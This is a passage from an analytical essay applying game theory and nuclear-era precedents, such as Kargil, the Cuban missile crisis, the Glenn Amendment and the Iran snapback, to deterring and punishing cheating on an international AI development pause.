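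But someone has to enforce the cap, because each state would do better by exceeding it. Green and Porter's price wars need no enforcement, since each firm does what suits it best while the others compete. A capped race would need a separate threat to punish violations of the cap, and inspectors at a time when the two governments trust each other least. Controls built into AI chips might help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements based on such controls may leave a state with less to gain from defecting first. If both states trusted the controls, they could use them to raise the limit by a set amount and lower it again on a set date.

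The end date has to hold even if one state is losing. A violator that enters the joint race with a secret lead may still be ahead when it ends, and the victim will then want more time. Delay is risky because, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the states' AI capabilities may get too far ahead of safety for them to want to stop. The states could reduce this risk by letting the victim catch up before the joint race begins, but they would then have to determine who cheated.

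Returning to the old limit is the hardest part to arrange. A railway can put its price back up in a week, but after an AI race both states have more capable systems and know how to build them. Restoring the pause would end the danger of training even stronger systems, but in Gan's model existing systems stay dangerous for as long as they are in use, and only safety research reduces that danger.

Both states would therefore have to wait for safety to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, safety advances half as fast as capabilities do in a full race. At that rate, if safety and capabilities start level, a one-year race has to be followed by a year with no progress in capabilities, and a two-year race by two years. Until then, the states could lock away the models they had trained, but their engineers would still know how to make them.

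## Does the danger of a full race make small cheating safe?

The violator in the running example hid a whole training run. A more cautious one might exceed the limit by a few per cent or leave some chips off the register. If a race could end in catastrophe, few governments would start even a short one over such a small breach.

Nuclear strategists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when the United States threatened to answer Soviet aggression with massive nuclear retaliation. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate in the same way, the threat was hard to believe over anything less than an attack on the United States itself. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that smaller wars become more tempting as both sides grow surer that neither will start a nuclear war. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox,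 Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, quotes Robert Jervis's later version, that a military balance stable at the level of all-out nuclear war "will become less stable at lower levels of violence".

The argument carries over to AI if both governments think a full race would be ruinous. Neither will then start a race over a breach that harms it less than the race would. If the victim has no other way to respond, such a breach goes unpunished, and a violator that knows this can safely commit one and then repeat it.

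### One slice at a time

In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a child whose parents forbid it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight. Schelling thought small violations of a truce could grow in the same way, with no single one bad enough to provoke a response. This is called salami tactics, after the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have cut off his rivals "like slices of salami".

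In the running example, racing adds 1 to a state's own payoff and takes 3 from its rival's. Suppose that a small breach goes a fifth of the way from the limit to full speed for a year, so the violator gains 0.2 and the victim loses 0.6. The victim can respond only with a year of mutual racing, in which it would lose 2, so it does nothing about any single breach. After ten such breaches, the violator has gained 2 and the victim has lost 6, three times what it would have lost in the race.

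A victim that saw all ten coming would race after the first. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, worked out that the victim of such a step should give in when

r > v(i + x).

Here r is the victim's loss from retaliating, v is the probability that retaliation works, i is what the victim has just lost, and x is what it expects to lose later if it gives in. In Maass's model, retaliation can undo the step, as when an army retakes a border post. Racing can't make the violator forget what it learned, so in the AI case i drops out and only future losses matter. If a year of racing would certainly stop further breaches, the victim should race only if it would otherwise expect at least four more. If racing has an even chance of stopping them, the threshold rises to seven.

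The violator therefore has to make each breach look like the final one. Schelling described how a state can trespass, pretend it was an accident if it meets resistance, and carry on if it doesn't. An AI power might blame its first overrun on a faulty meter, call the second safety research, and blame the third on a company acting alone.

### Smaller punishments for smaller breaches

The victim is in a better position if it can respond without starting a full race, for example by exceeding the limit by as much as the violator did. If both states then go a fifth of the way to full speed for a year, each loses only 0.4. The table compares this with heavier responses, ignoring discounting.

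| Response, lasting one year | Cost to each state | Further breaches the victim must expect, if the response is sure to stop them | The same, if it has an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go a fifth of the way to full speed | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Both go halfway | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Both race at full speed | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The mildest response is still enough to deter a small breach. With δ = 0.9, a loss of 0.4 a year later is equivalent to a loss of 0.36 today, which is more than the 0.2 the violator gains.

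But the response hurts both states, so both would again rather skip it. In this example, it deters a breach only if the victim carries it out at least 56% of the time. If the violator can negotiate its way out two times in three, the response has to make it lose 0.67, which means going a third of the way to full speed instead of a fifth. The victim also loses 0.67, so it has even more reason to negotiate the punishment away. If the victim always does so, having milder responses doesn't help, and it again loses 6 from ten breaches.

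A small penance would avoid this. If the violator keeps to the limit for a year while the victim goes a fifth of the way to full speed, the victim gains 0.2 and the violator loses 0.6.

Punishments outside AI, such as tariffs, would not add to the danger of a race. Maass recommends preparing a range of non-military punishments, because nobody believes a threat of major war over a minor interest. But his account of Russia shows that they can fail. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia's prime minister estimated that they had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea. Maass thinks Vladimir Putin probably expected some punishment and considered the territory worth it. A response proportional to the size of a breach may likewise be too weak if the violator values the breach much more than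 its size suggests.

### Do nuclear rivals fight more small wars?

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Early the next year, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, near Kargil. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur, 2005) describes how they took a strip of land 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, while Pakistan claimed that they were independent fighters. India increased its force there from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50 but ruled out a full-scale war, whereas in 1965 it had answered an attack on Kashmir by widening the war. The fighting at Kargil killed more than 1,000 people, and Pakistan withdrew in July under an arrangement the United States brokered.

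Most scholars regard Kargil as an example of the paradox. Krepon quotes an Indian government review, which concluded that Pakistan had exploited a margin below the threshold for a major war. Kapur disagrees with the usual explanation, that small attacks become safer when they are unlikely to lead to nuclear war. If India had thought nuclear war unlikely, he argues, it could have used its much larger army to crush Pakistan. He thinks Pakistan felt safe because India feared that a full conventional war would turn nuclear. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister of Pakistan, told him that the army's leaders saw it this way.

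Kapur's argument implies that making limited responses to AI cheating safer would help to deter a state that is behind, but might embolden one that is ahead. A state that is behind would probably lose a limited race, so if it cheats a little, it relies on its rival's fear that any response will grow into a full race. A state that is ahead has less to fear from a limited race.

Kargil turned out badly for Pakistan, which lost hundreds of soldiers, became diplomatically isolated and had a military coup that October. But Pakistan had also been arming and training militants in Indian Kashmir for about a decade, a smaller and more deniable form of aggression, and India had not attacked their bases across the Line of Control.

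We can't judge from one war whether nuclear weapons make small conflicts more common. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. The odds of war were much lower when both had them, but nuclear weapons also seemed to encourage risk-taking in less intense disputes. These results support the stability-instability paradox.

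Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller tried to replicate the study and found that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they noted that earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found no significant difference in how often such pairs fought wars or clashed at a lower level. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars. But so few states have nuclear weapons that these methods could easily miss a real effect.

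Researchers also disagree about which pairs of states are comparable and what counts as a conflict. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how pairs of states differ. The evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners weakened, but the evidence that they protect their owners from military disputes held up. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argued that earlier results were mixed because the studies had left out indirect conflict. When they included it, they found significantly more indirect conflict between states that both had nuclear weapons.

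Most of these studies look at who has nuclear weapons, but the paradox is about whether either side would gain by using them first. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) modelled that incentive and found that a first-strike advantage makes conventional war much less likely, as Snyder's argument implies. Overall, there is weak evidence that nuclear rivals fight more small wars directly, and somewhat better evidence that they do each other more harm indirectly. A secret training run carried out by a nominally independent company, or in a third country, would be more like indirect conflict.

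### Why a violator might hold back

The violator also fears a race. With δ = 0.9, a small breach that gains it 0.2 isn't worth committing if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the victim will respond with a year of full racing. If the race would be permanent, a chance of about 1% is enough to deter the violator. It may therefore hesitate even if the victim would probably do nothing.

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that states facing a nuclear-armed opponent were more reluctant to use violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. That would fit a violator that is willing to start a crisis but careful about how far it escalates.

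A violator can easily go too far by mistake, because it doesn't know exactly what its rival will tolerate. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had misjudged this in Cuba. He suggested that a state that can't promise to punish every small trespass might benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting. Such a reputation is close to the threats left to chance in the next section.

The victim may also be right to let some breaches go. Schelling pointed out that no country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. In the running example, a rival that stays a fifth of the way to full speed every year leaves the victim with 1.4 a year, which is less than the 2 it was promised but far better than the 0 it would get from a permanent race. If the limit includes a safety margin, a small overrun may do no harm. But patience can lose the victim almost everything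 it was promised, because if a permanent race were the only alternative, it would do better to put up with anything short of two-thirds of the way to full speed.

### When small breaches add up

Small AI breaches may be harder to contain than small territorial ones. India retook the heights above Kargil, but an AI violator keeps what it learns, and ten modest training runs might teach it enough to build a system it could not have built after any one of them. A victim that waits until the pattern is obvious may be too far behind for racing to help.

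An overrun of the same small percentage also becomes more serious as countries add chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumed, then after two years 5% of a country's chips can do as much computing as 80% could at the start.

But repeated breaches make the violator's excuses harder to believe. Suppose the victim initially sees a 10% chance that its rival is a deliberate cheat. Honest states exceed the limit by mistake in 20% of years, and cheats exceed it in 90%. After one overrun, the victim should raise its estimate to 33%. After overruns in two consecutive years, the estimate should be 69%, and after three, 91%. A victim that kept count would therefore probably respond before the violator in the earlier example reached its tenth breach.

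Keeping count would be easier if the agreement based punishment on each state's total overrun since signing. A violator would then gain nothing by splitting a large breach into ten small ones. But the victim would need inspectors who could detect an overrun of a few per cent, and a violator could still hide overruns too small for them to measure.

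## Can a threat work if nobody fully controls it?

A government that would never start a race over a small breach could still do something that might start one. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called this a threat that leaves something to chance. He was thinking of nuclear war, which no sane government would choose. But a government can make nuclear war more likely by putting its forces on alert or fighting a small war near its rival's troops.

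For the threat "we might retaliate" to work, the uncertainty has to come from something the government doesn't fully control, such as a false warning, a misunderstanding or an officer who exceeds his orders. A government that only says it might retaliate admits that it is still free to choose, and its rival can guess that it will choose not to when retaliation would hurt both.

Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope, where someone may slip despite trying not to and drag down anyone roped to them. At the edge of a cliff, by contrast, they could decide not to jump. Brinkmanship means stepping onto the slope on purpose, so that the other side backs down to get both of them to safety.

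### How much risk is enough?

Suppose the violator gains 1 from a breach and would lose 10 in a race. If a breach leads to a race with probability p, the violator can expect to gain 1 − 10p, so it has no reason to cheat once p reaches 10%. The expected loss from the punishment is then 1, a tenth of the loss if a race were certain.

The size of a threat matters because threats can fail and then be carried out. The violator may misunderstand the threat, or value the breach more than anyone realised. Suppose that deterring a breach is worth 1 to the victim, that a race would also harm the victim, by 10, and that one would-be violator in five will cheat whatever the threat. Threatening a certain race is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 to the victim, which is worse than making no threat and putting up with the breach. If a 10% chance of a race still deters the other four, threatening it is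 worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6.

A threat of this kind also stays credible when no race follows a breach. A government that promises to race after any breach, and then doesn't, has shown that it was bluffing. If it promised only a 10% chance of racing, the violator can't tell whether it was bluffing. Schelling compared a state that gets away with such a gamble to someone who survives one turn of Russian roulette, whose survival doesn't show that the game is safe.

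### Ten false alarms

States that keep the agreement also risk a race, because an alarm can be false. If each false alarm has a 10% chance of starting a race, ten false alarms have about a 65% chance of starting at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if neither state ever cheats.

How long it takes to reach ten false alarms depends on the monitoring. With the alarm rates from the section on short races, 5% in honest years and 50% in years when one state cheats, it would take about 200 years. But cheating would raise the chance of an alarm by only 45 percentage points, so to deter a breach, each alarm would need a 22% chance of starting a race. Honest states would face a race about every 90 years on average, compared with every 20 years if every alarm started one. The average loss to each state would fall from 0.5 a year to 0.11.

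That is a large reduction, but it only reaches the limit already worked out for joint punishments, so a lottery is no better than a short race of exactly the right size. A lottery is useful when the only available punishment is too large. Two states that could reliably race for a year or two and then stop wouldn't need one, but they might if any race, once begun, would run to the end.

### Who holds out longer?

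The risk can also continue until one side gives way. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner can't stop it, and it runs until the rival meets the owner's demands. An AI race after a breach would be similar if each week carried some chance of catastrophe. The weekly risk would have to be small, because the violator needs time to comply. At 1% a week, a violator that took eight weeks to close its site and admit inspectors would expose both states to a total risk of about 8%.

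In the late 1980s the political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of this kind of contest. Neither state ever chooses disaster. Each can give in or raise the risk a little further, and the contest goes on until one gives in or disaster strikes. The most risk a state would accept in order to win is

(value of winning − value of giving in) / (value of winning − value of disaster).

This fraction measures the state's resolve. In the running example, with δ = 0.9, suppose a catastrophe is worth −100 to each state, and ignore the ordinary costs of racing. The risk each state would accept depends on what they are fighting over.

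| What the dispute is about | Most risk the victim would accept | Most risk the violator would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the violator stops or races alone forever | 25% | 7.7% |
| Whether the violator serves a year of penance or is forgiven | 0.8% | 2.5% |

If both states knew these numbers, the less resolved one would give in at once. The victim would win the first dispute, because it would lose 30 by giving in and the violator would lose only 10. But the violator would win the second, because it would lose 3 from a year of penance and the victim would gain only 1. Brinkmanship could therefore end a breach, but a state that planned to stop as soon as its rival challenged it would still gain from the breach. The risk of a race can deter such a state only if it begins with the breach itself, before the state has a chance to back down.

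In reality each state knows its own limit but has to guess the other's. It may raise the risk in the hope that its rival will give in first. In Powell's models the more resolved state can lose, for instance because it thinks its rival is even more determined. This uncertainty also makes the contest dangerous, since two states that knew each other's limits would never need to run any risk.

### Who could switch it off?

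Suppose the two states agree that after any breach a computer will draw a number from one to ten, and that they will race if it draws a one. Racing would leave each of them worse off by 10, so each faces an expected loss of 1 before the draw. Both would like to cancel the draw beforehand, or to ignore the result if it is a one. The lottery makes it less likely that they will have to decide whether to race, but it doesn't make racing more attractive if they do. It therefore won't deter a violator that expects them to ignore the result.

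Schelling worried about the same thing. In 1966 he wrote that even if the United States tried to commit itself, the Soviets would probably expect it to think again and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance". He concluded that a government had to get into a position where it couldn't fail to react.

If neither government can control the risk, forgiving a breach does not weaken the deterrent. They can restore the agreement on the day they discover the breach, because the violator will already have faced a 10% chance of a race that neither could have stopped. But this requires that they have very little control. If they could halt half of the races that began this way, a breach would need to carry a 20% chance of starting one to keep the chance of an unstoppable race at 10%.

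### What could get out of hand?

Strategists still recommend brinkmanship. In August 2026 War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, published a case for using Schelling's idea to deter Chinese aggression when people doubt American threats. Warships and aircraft operate close together around Taiwan, so it is easy to see how an incident there could grow into a war. Two governments that are suspicious of each other's data centres have no similar point of contact, so the risk would have to come from somewhere else.

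The lack of control might come from AI companies. A company that heard about a breach might resume training before its government could stop it, because it expected permission soon or feared that its competitors had already started. But a frontier training run takes a long time and a lot of electricity, so a government that wanted to stop one usually could. A government too weak to stop its companies after a breach would also struggle to restrain them beforehand, so its rival would keep finding breaches that no government had ordered.

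Domestic pressure could make forgiveness politically impossible. Schelling thought that many senators' anger at President Kennedy's restraint over Cuba may have helped show the Soviets that his patience had limits. But voters and legislators can only be angry about a breach they have heard of. In the running example, a few analysts and one defector know about the hidden data centre, and both governments would have good reason to settle the matter quietly. Requiring inspectors to publish their findings would make that harder.

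The proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on sabotage, which could escalate in ways neither side intended. A cyberattack on a secret data centre might spread to a power grid, kill people and provoke retaliation. Schelling described a similar risk in limited war, which hurts the enemy directly and also raises the chance of a much larger war. He thought this added risk could make limited war an effective threat even for a side that didn't expect to win it. Unlike racing, sabotage also sets the violator back. But the victim still has to decide to attack, and if it would rather forgive than race, it may also prefer forgiveness to sabotage.

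The danger of AI development itself comes closest to the kind of threat the theory requires. The danger begins with the breach, nobody has to carry it out, and no later agreement can remove a risk both states have already run. But nobody can set it at the right level, and only the violator's estimate of it affects the decision to cheat. A government that orders a secret training run probably believes its engineers can manage the danger.

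Since T already accounts for this danger, the danger has not deterred a violator that is still tempted to cheat. The victim could increase the danger by racing too, but it controls that decision and could reverse it.

A serious accident might not stop the race either. Tan argues that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of an existential one, will not slow a race to artificial general intelligence already under way, because the winner would still take everything. This is a reason to doubt that two states could let a race begin and rely on an accident to end it.

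### What the Cuban missile crisis shows

The best-known case of brinkmanship is the crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy sent the US Navy to blockade Cuba after discovering Soviet nuclear missiles there. The blockade made a clash at sea more likely, though it couldn't remove the missiles already on the island. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott describe other incidents that made the crisis seem to be slipping out of control. A confused American pilot flew a U-2 spy plane into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false warnings of missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. On the usual reading, he was less willing than Kennedy to risk war.

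Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) apply a quantitative model of brinkmanship to the Cuban missile crisis, and their results suggest that it came very close to disaster. If brinkmanship worked, it carried a risk that few people would knowingly accept for the sake of an AI agreement. They also stress that a strategist must use the smallest threat that will work, because threats can fail or be carried out by accident.

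The crisis also shows how hard leaders try to take back control. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb any Soviet anti-aircraft site that shot down an American plane. When a site shot one down, Kennedy decided to wait. His brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day. Each leader had built up the risk and then used what control he still had to reduce it. A violator that expected its victim to do the same would be less afraid of a race.

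Pauly and McDermott criticise Schelling for leaving human choice out of the final steps to nuclear war. Unless there is a doomsday machine, an accident starts a nuclear war only if someone decides to respond with nuclear weapons. Powell had concluded that if leaders keep control and behave rationally, nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott answer that the leaders themselves are a source of chance. They may overreact to an accident, lose their temper after a humiliation, or misread an unauthorised act by a subordinate on the other side. Neither leader can be sure what the other is feeling, so each has reason to fear an irrational response.

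By this reasoning, a state that cheated on an AI agreement should worry that the victim will retaliate in anger, even if the victim's interests favour forgiveness. Such retaliation seems most likely in the first few days. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, but a dispute about a training run could go on for months while experts argued over electricity records. That would leave time for anger to fade and for diplomats to make a deal.

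A risk can't deter the other side if they don't know about it. In 1962, American destroyers dropped practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The torpedo made disaster more likely without deterring the Americans. The same would be true of an AI company that was secretly ready to restart.

One crisis can't settle how well brinkmanship works, and other cases are open to dispute. Schelling believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 worked because it was risky, but he couldn't show what would have happened otherwise. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann compared more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to change their behaviour, and found that threats by nuclear powers were no more likely to succeed than those by other states. This is discouraging for a victim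 that hopes to frighten a violator into stopping, but it is weaker evidence about whether the threat would have deterred the violation in the first place.

### Would the violator believe in the risk?

Governments can easily pretend to have less control than they do. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling noted that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington then, and thought a government with a large defence budget and a reputation for responsibility should find a better way to make its threats believable than a show of temper.

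A government that really has lost some control will be embarrassed to admit it. Few presidents would tell a rival, let alone their own voters, that they couldn't stop an AI company from restarting a dangerous project.

The victim could make up for its rival's doubts by creating a larger risk, but honest states would also face that risk after every false alarm. The table assumes, as before, that the violator gains 1 from a breach and would lose 10 from a race.

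| Violator's belief that the risk is real | Chance of a race needed after each alarm | Chance of at least one race in ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 89% |
| 25% | 40% | Over 99% |

Doubt would also grow each time a breach passed without a race. Suppose a state initially thinks its rival's 10% threat is as likely to be real as a bluff. After seeing ten breaches pass without a race, it should put the chance that the threat is real at about 26%. Each unpunished breach therefore makes the next one more tempting, even if the risk was real.

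The hardest thing to defend is deliberately creating a danger that the agreement exists to prevent. People in other countries would share that danger without having agreed to it. A small chance of a race is better than a certain one, but this justifies the threat only if the race would really have happened. If the two governments would otherwise have forgiven each other, the threat adds a risk of a race where there was none, and the benefit is that it prevents some breaches. With the alarm rates above, and a violator that fully believed in the threat, honest states would face about a 1.1% chance of a race every year. Over 30 years the chance is more than one in four, and it is hard to imagine a legislature approving an agreement on those terms.

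## Can a government hand the decision to someone who will not forgive?

A government with too much control over its response to leave it to chance could delegate it instead. If its rival expects it to forgive a breach, it can appoint an agent who won't, and let the agent decide. Economists call this strategic delegation. Schelling noticed that it is common, since extortionists hire sadists to collect their money, and a government may make a show of giving authority to a general whose views everybody knows.

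Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked when the owner of a firm gains by telling its manager to pursue something other than profit. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner wants a manager who overproduces. In a textbook case with a straight-line demand curve, each firm would earn 400 if both managers maximised profit. If only one owner also rewards sales, that firm's profit can rise to 450, because the rival cuts production when it expects an aggressive competitor. The rival's profit falls to 225. If both owners reward sales, each firm earns only 288.

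When firms compete on price, the result reverses. An aggressive manager provokes the rival into cutting its price, so owners prefer managers who are less aggressive than they are. A hawkish agent therefore helps only if the other side responds to toughness by backing off. A state considering a breach might back off, but one that already suspects its rival of cheating might speed up its AI development.

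The economist Kenneth Rogoff applied delegation to governments in 1985. A government that has promised low inflation is tempted to let prices rise once workers have agreed their wages, because this briefly reduces unemployment. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so inflation rises but unemployment doesn't fall. Rogoff showed that society does better with a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. But the banker shouldn't care only about inflation, or they would do too little when an unexpected shock hit the economy.

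### An agent who minds falling behind

The agent has to prefer racing even to a pause that the violator is offering to restore. Merely being tougher than the government would not be enough, because the government in the running example is already willing to race against a rival that keeps racing.

One reason for the victim to race before restoring the pause is that the violator keeps what it learned, and a pause freezes its lead. Suppose each year behind lowers the victim's payoff by k. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, restoring the pause at once is worth 20 − 10k, because the lead lasts forever. Suppose also that the victim could catch up in one year of racing, since followers can copy some of what leaders do. Racing for that year and then restoring the pause is worth 18 − k, so racing first is better when k is above 2/9 (about 0.22).

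| After a breach | Value to a government with k = 0.1 | Value to an agent with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the pause at once | 19 | 15 |
| Race for a year, then restore the pause | 17.9 | 17.5 |
| Restore the pause at once, and the violator hands over what it learned | 20 | 20 |

After a breach, the government would forgive, but an agent with authority over the decision would resume the race. Leaving aside any value it puts on its lead, a potential violator that expects forgiveness still gains 1 by cheating. If it expects a year of racing, it gets 19.2 from cheating and 20 from complying, so it complies. The government therefore benefits from the agent's refusal to forgive, and the race never happens.

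This works only if the race closes the lead. If the violator would still be ahead after a year of racing, the agent loses 10k from being behind whether it races or forgives, so it would forgive no matter how much it minded being behind. The last row of the table is also a problem, because an agent who cares only about the lead will settle as soon as the violator gives the lead back. As the section on compensation showed, the violator still gains by cheating unless it has to give up something it values at 1.11 or more. The agent's instructions would have to require that as well.

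### Would the violator believe in the agent?

The violator must know about the mandate before it decides whether to cheat, and must expect the government not to overrule the agent afterwards. In the example, the government gains 1.1 by overruling the agent after a breach. The violator gains 2 from avoiding the race and could offer the government most of that. So the mandate is safe only if the government would lose more than 3.1, in votes or reputation, by overruling the agent. If the mandate required racing forever, the two states together would gain about 39 by cancelling it. A government can therefore protect a mild mandate far more easily than a drastic one.

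Appointing an unforgiving agent does not make the threat credible if the agent's instructions are secret. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that outsiders can't see can commit anyone. A rival can't react to instructions it can't see, so the government may as well give the ones that suit it best, which here means telling the agent to forgive, and the rival can work this out. For example, a president could appoint a famous hawk and privately tell him to accept the first apology, and a violator would have to take that possibility into account.

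Katz's negative result holds when everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting the agent to work hard, and when principal and agent have the same tastes for income and effort. He thought these conditions usually fail. When they do, governments choose contract terms for domestic reasons, and those terms may commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a government may judge its intelligence chief harshly for every threat he misses, to keep him alert. A rival could reasonably expect that chief to oppose forgiveness, even without seeing his instructions.

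Making a contract public doesn't stop the parties from revoking it. A firm that builds a factory is stuck with it, but as *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* noted, the parties to a contract can cancel it whenever both would gain. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep production high, hoping to deter a competitor from entering. If the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers both want to cut production. When they know the same things about each other, they rewrite the contract, and the competitor, expecting this, is not deterred.

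The result changes if the firm or its workers know something the other doesn't. Each may then suspect that an offer to rewrite the contract is an attempt to exploit what it doesn't know. They may therefore fail to agree on cutting production even though both would gain, so the commitment can survive. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Kockesen, 2015) studies similar contracts in games where one side moves and the other responds, roughly as a violator and victim do. If the first side can see the contract, the responder gets the best outcome available from any response that it would not later renegotiate.

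An intelligence agency might know much more than its government about how far a secret programme had got. If the government offered it a larger budget to drop the punishment, the agency could exaggerate the danger to get more money, and the government might give up and let the punishment go ahead. This is possible but an odd thing to rely on, because a president can order an agency to hand over its files, while a firm has no similar way to find out what its workers are thinking.

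### Congress as the unforgiving agent

The United States has often limited its own choices by law. In 1972 it signed an interim agreement that let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based nuclear missiles, compared with 1,054 for the United States. Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment asking the president to seek a later treaty that did not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. *The Aftermath of SALT* recorded that the Nixon administration came to support the amendment. In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on an equal limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

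The amendment was only a request, but two-thirds of the Senate has to approve a treaty, so the Soviet leaders had good reason to believe that Ford couldn't get an unequal one approved. We don't know whether they would have accepted equality without the amendment. Jackson's task was also easier than punishing a breach, because his amendment helped to keep the United States out of a deal many senators disliked. A mandate to race would require someone to keep a deal suspended when most people wanted to restore it.

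The Glenn Amendment, part of a law passed in 1994, was closer to a punishment. If a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers exploded a nuclear device, the president had to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, and oppose World Bank loans to that country. He could delay the sanctions briefly but could not waive them. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on the 13th. Pakistan tested on 28 May, even though it had just seen the sanctions imposed on India.

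In July Congress exempted credit for food exports from the sanctions, in time for American farmers to compete for a sale of wheat to Pakistan. In October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it removed the time limit on waivers. President Bush lifted the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

The law was public and unambiguous, so India and Pakistan could see that sanctions were mandatory. But the sanctions hurt American farmers and exporters, who could lobby the same Congress that had written the law. The threat may have deterred other governments, since a decision not to test would not appear in the record. But India and Pakistan considered the bomb worth the sanctions, which turned out to be lighter than the law had specified.

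A mandate to resume AI development might last longer than one to impose sanctions, because sanctions cost exporters money, while AI companies could expect to profit from a return to racing. The companies would lobby to keep the punishment, which would help to deter a breach, but they would also have an interest in believing every accusation of one.

A law can also fail quietly if the official who has to trigger it ignores a breach. From 1985, the Pressler Amendment allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this until 1990, despite mounting evidence about Pakistan's nuclear programme, while the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The aid stopped only after those forces had left.

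### Sanctions that return unless someone stops them

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. So the negotiators agreed that the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto.

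Under Resolution 2231, any state that was party to the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or all the old sanctions would return. The state that had complained could end the process by reporting that the matter was settled. Otherwise, forgiving Iran took nine votes and no veto, so a single permanent member still in the deal could punish it by complaining and then vetoing the resolution.

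Britain, France and Germany began the countdown to restoring the sanctions on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the measure failed without a veto (Mishra, 2025). A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief for six months, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025). The sanctions returned that weekend.

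Russia and China replied that the sanctions had not returned. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had themselves broken the deal by going along with American sanctions after the United States left it in 2018. In their view, Resolution 2231 and the sanctions expired on 18 October 2025. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had earlier accused Iran of skipping procedure too.

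The reverse veto covered the return of the sanctions but not their enforcement. The committee overseeing them decides by consensus, so Russia and China can block any decision. By September 2026 it still had no chair and could not work, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported. That month the two countries also vetoed another year's mandate for the panel of experts meant to look for violations. Britain insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member. Iran maintained in a letter of 2 December that nothing was left to enforce, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

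The snapback was also slow. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, but the Europeans didn't trigger the snapback until 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They had reason to hesitate, because Iran had said in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Like resuming the race, using the punishment could end the agreement it was meant to protect. The punishment also hasn't brought Iran back into compliance. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported in October that UN inspectors still couldn't verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The inspectors had left Iran in June 2025 because of military attacks, before the snapback began.

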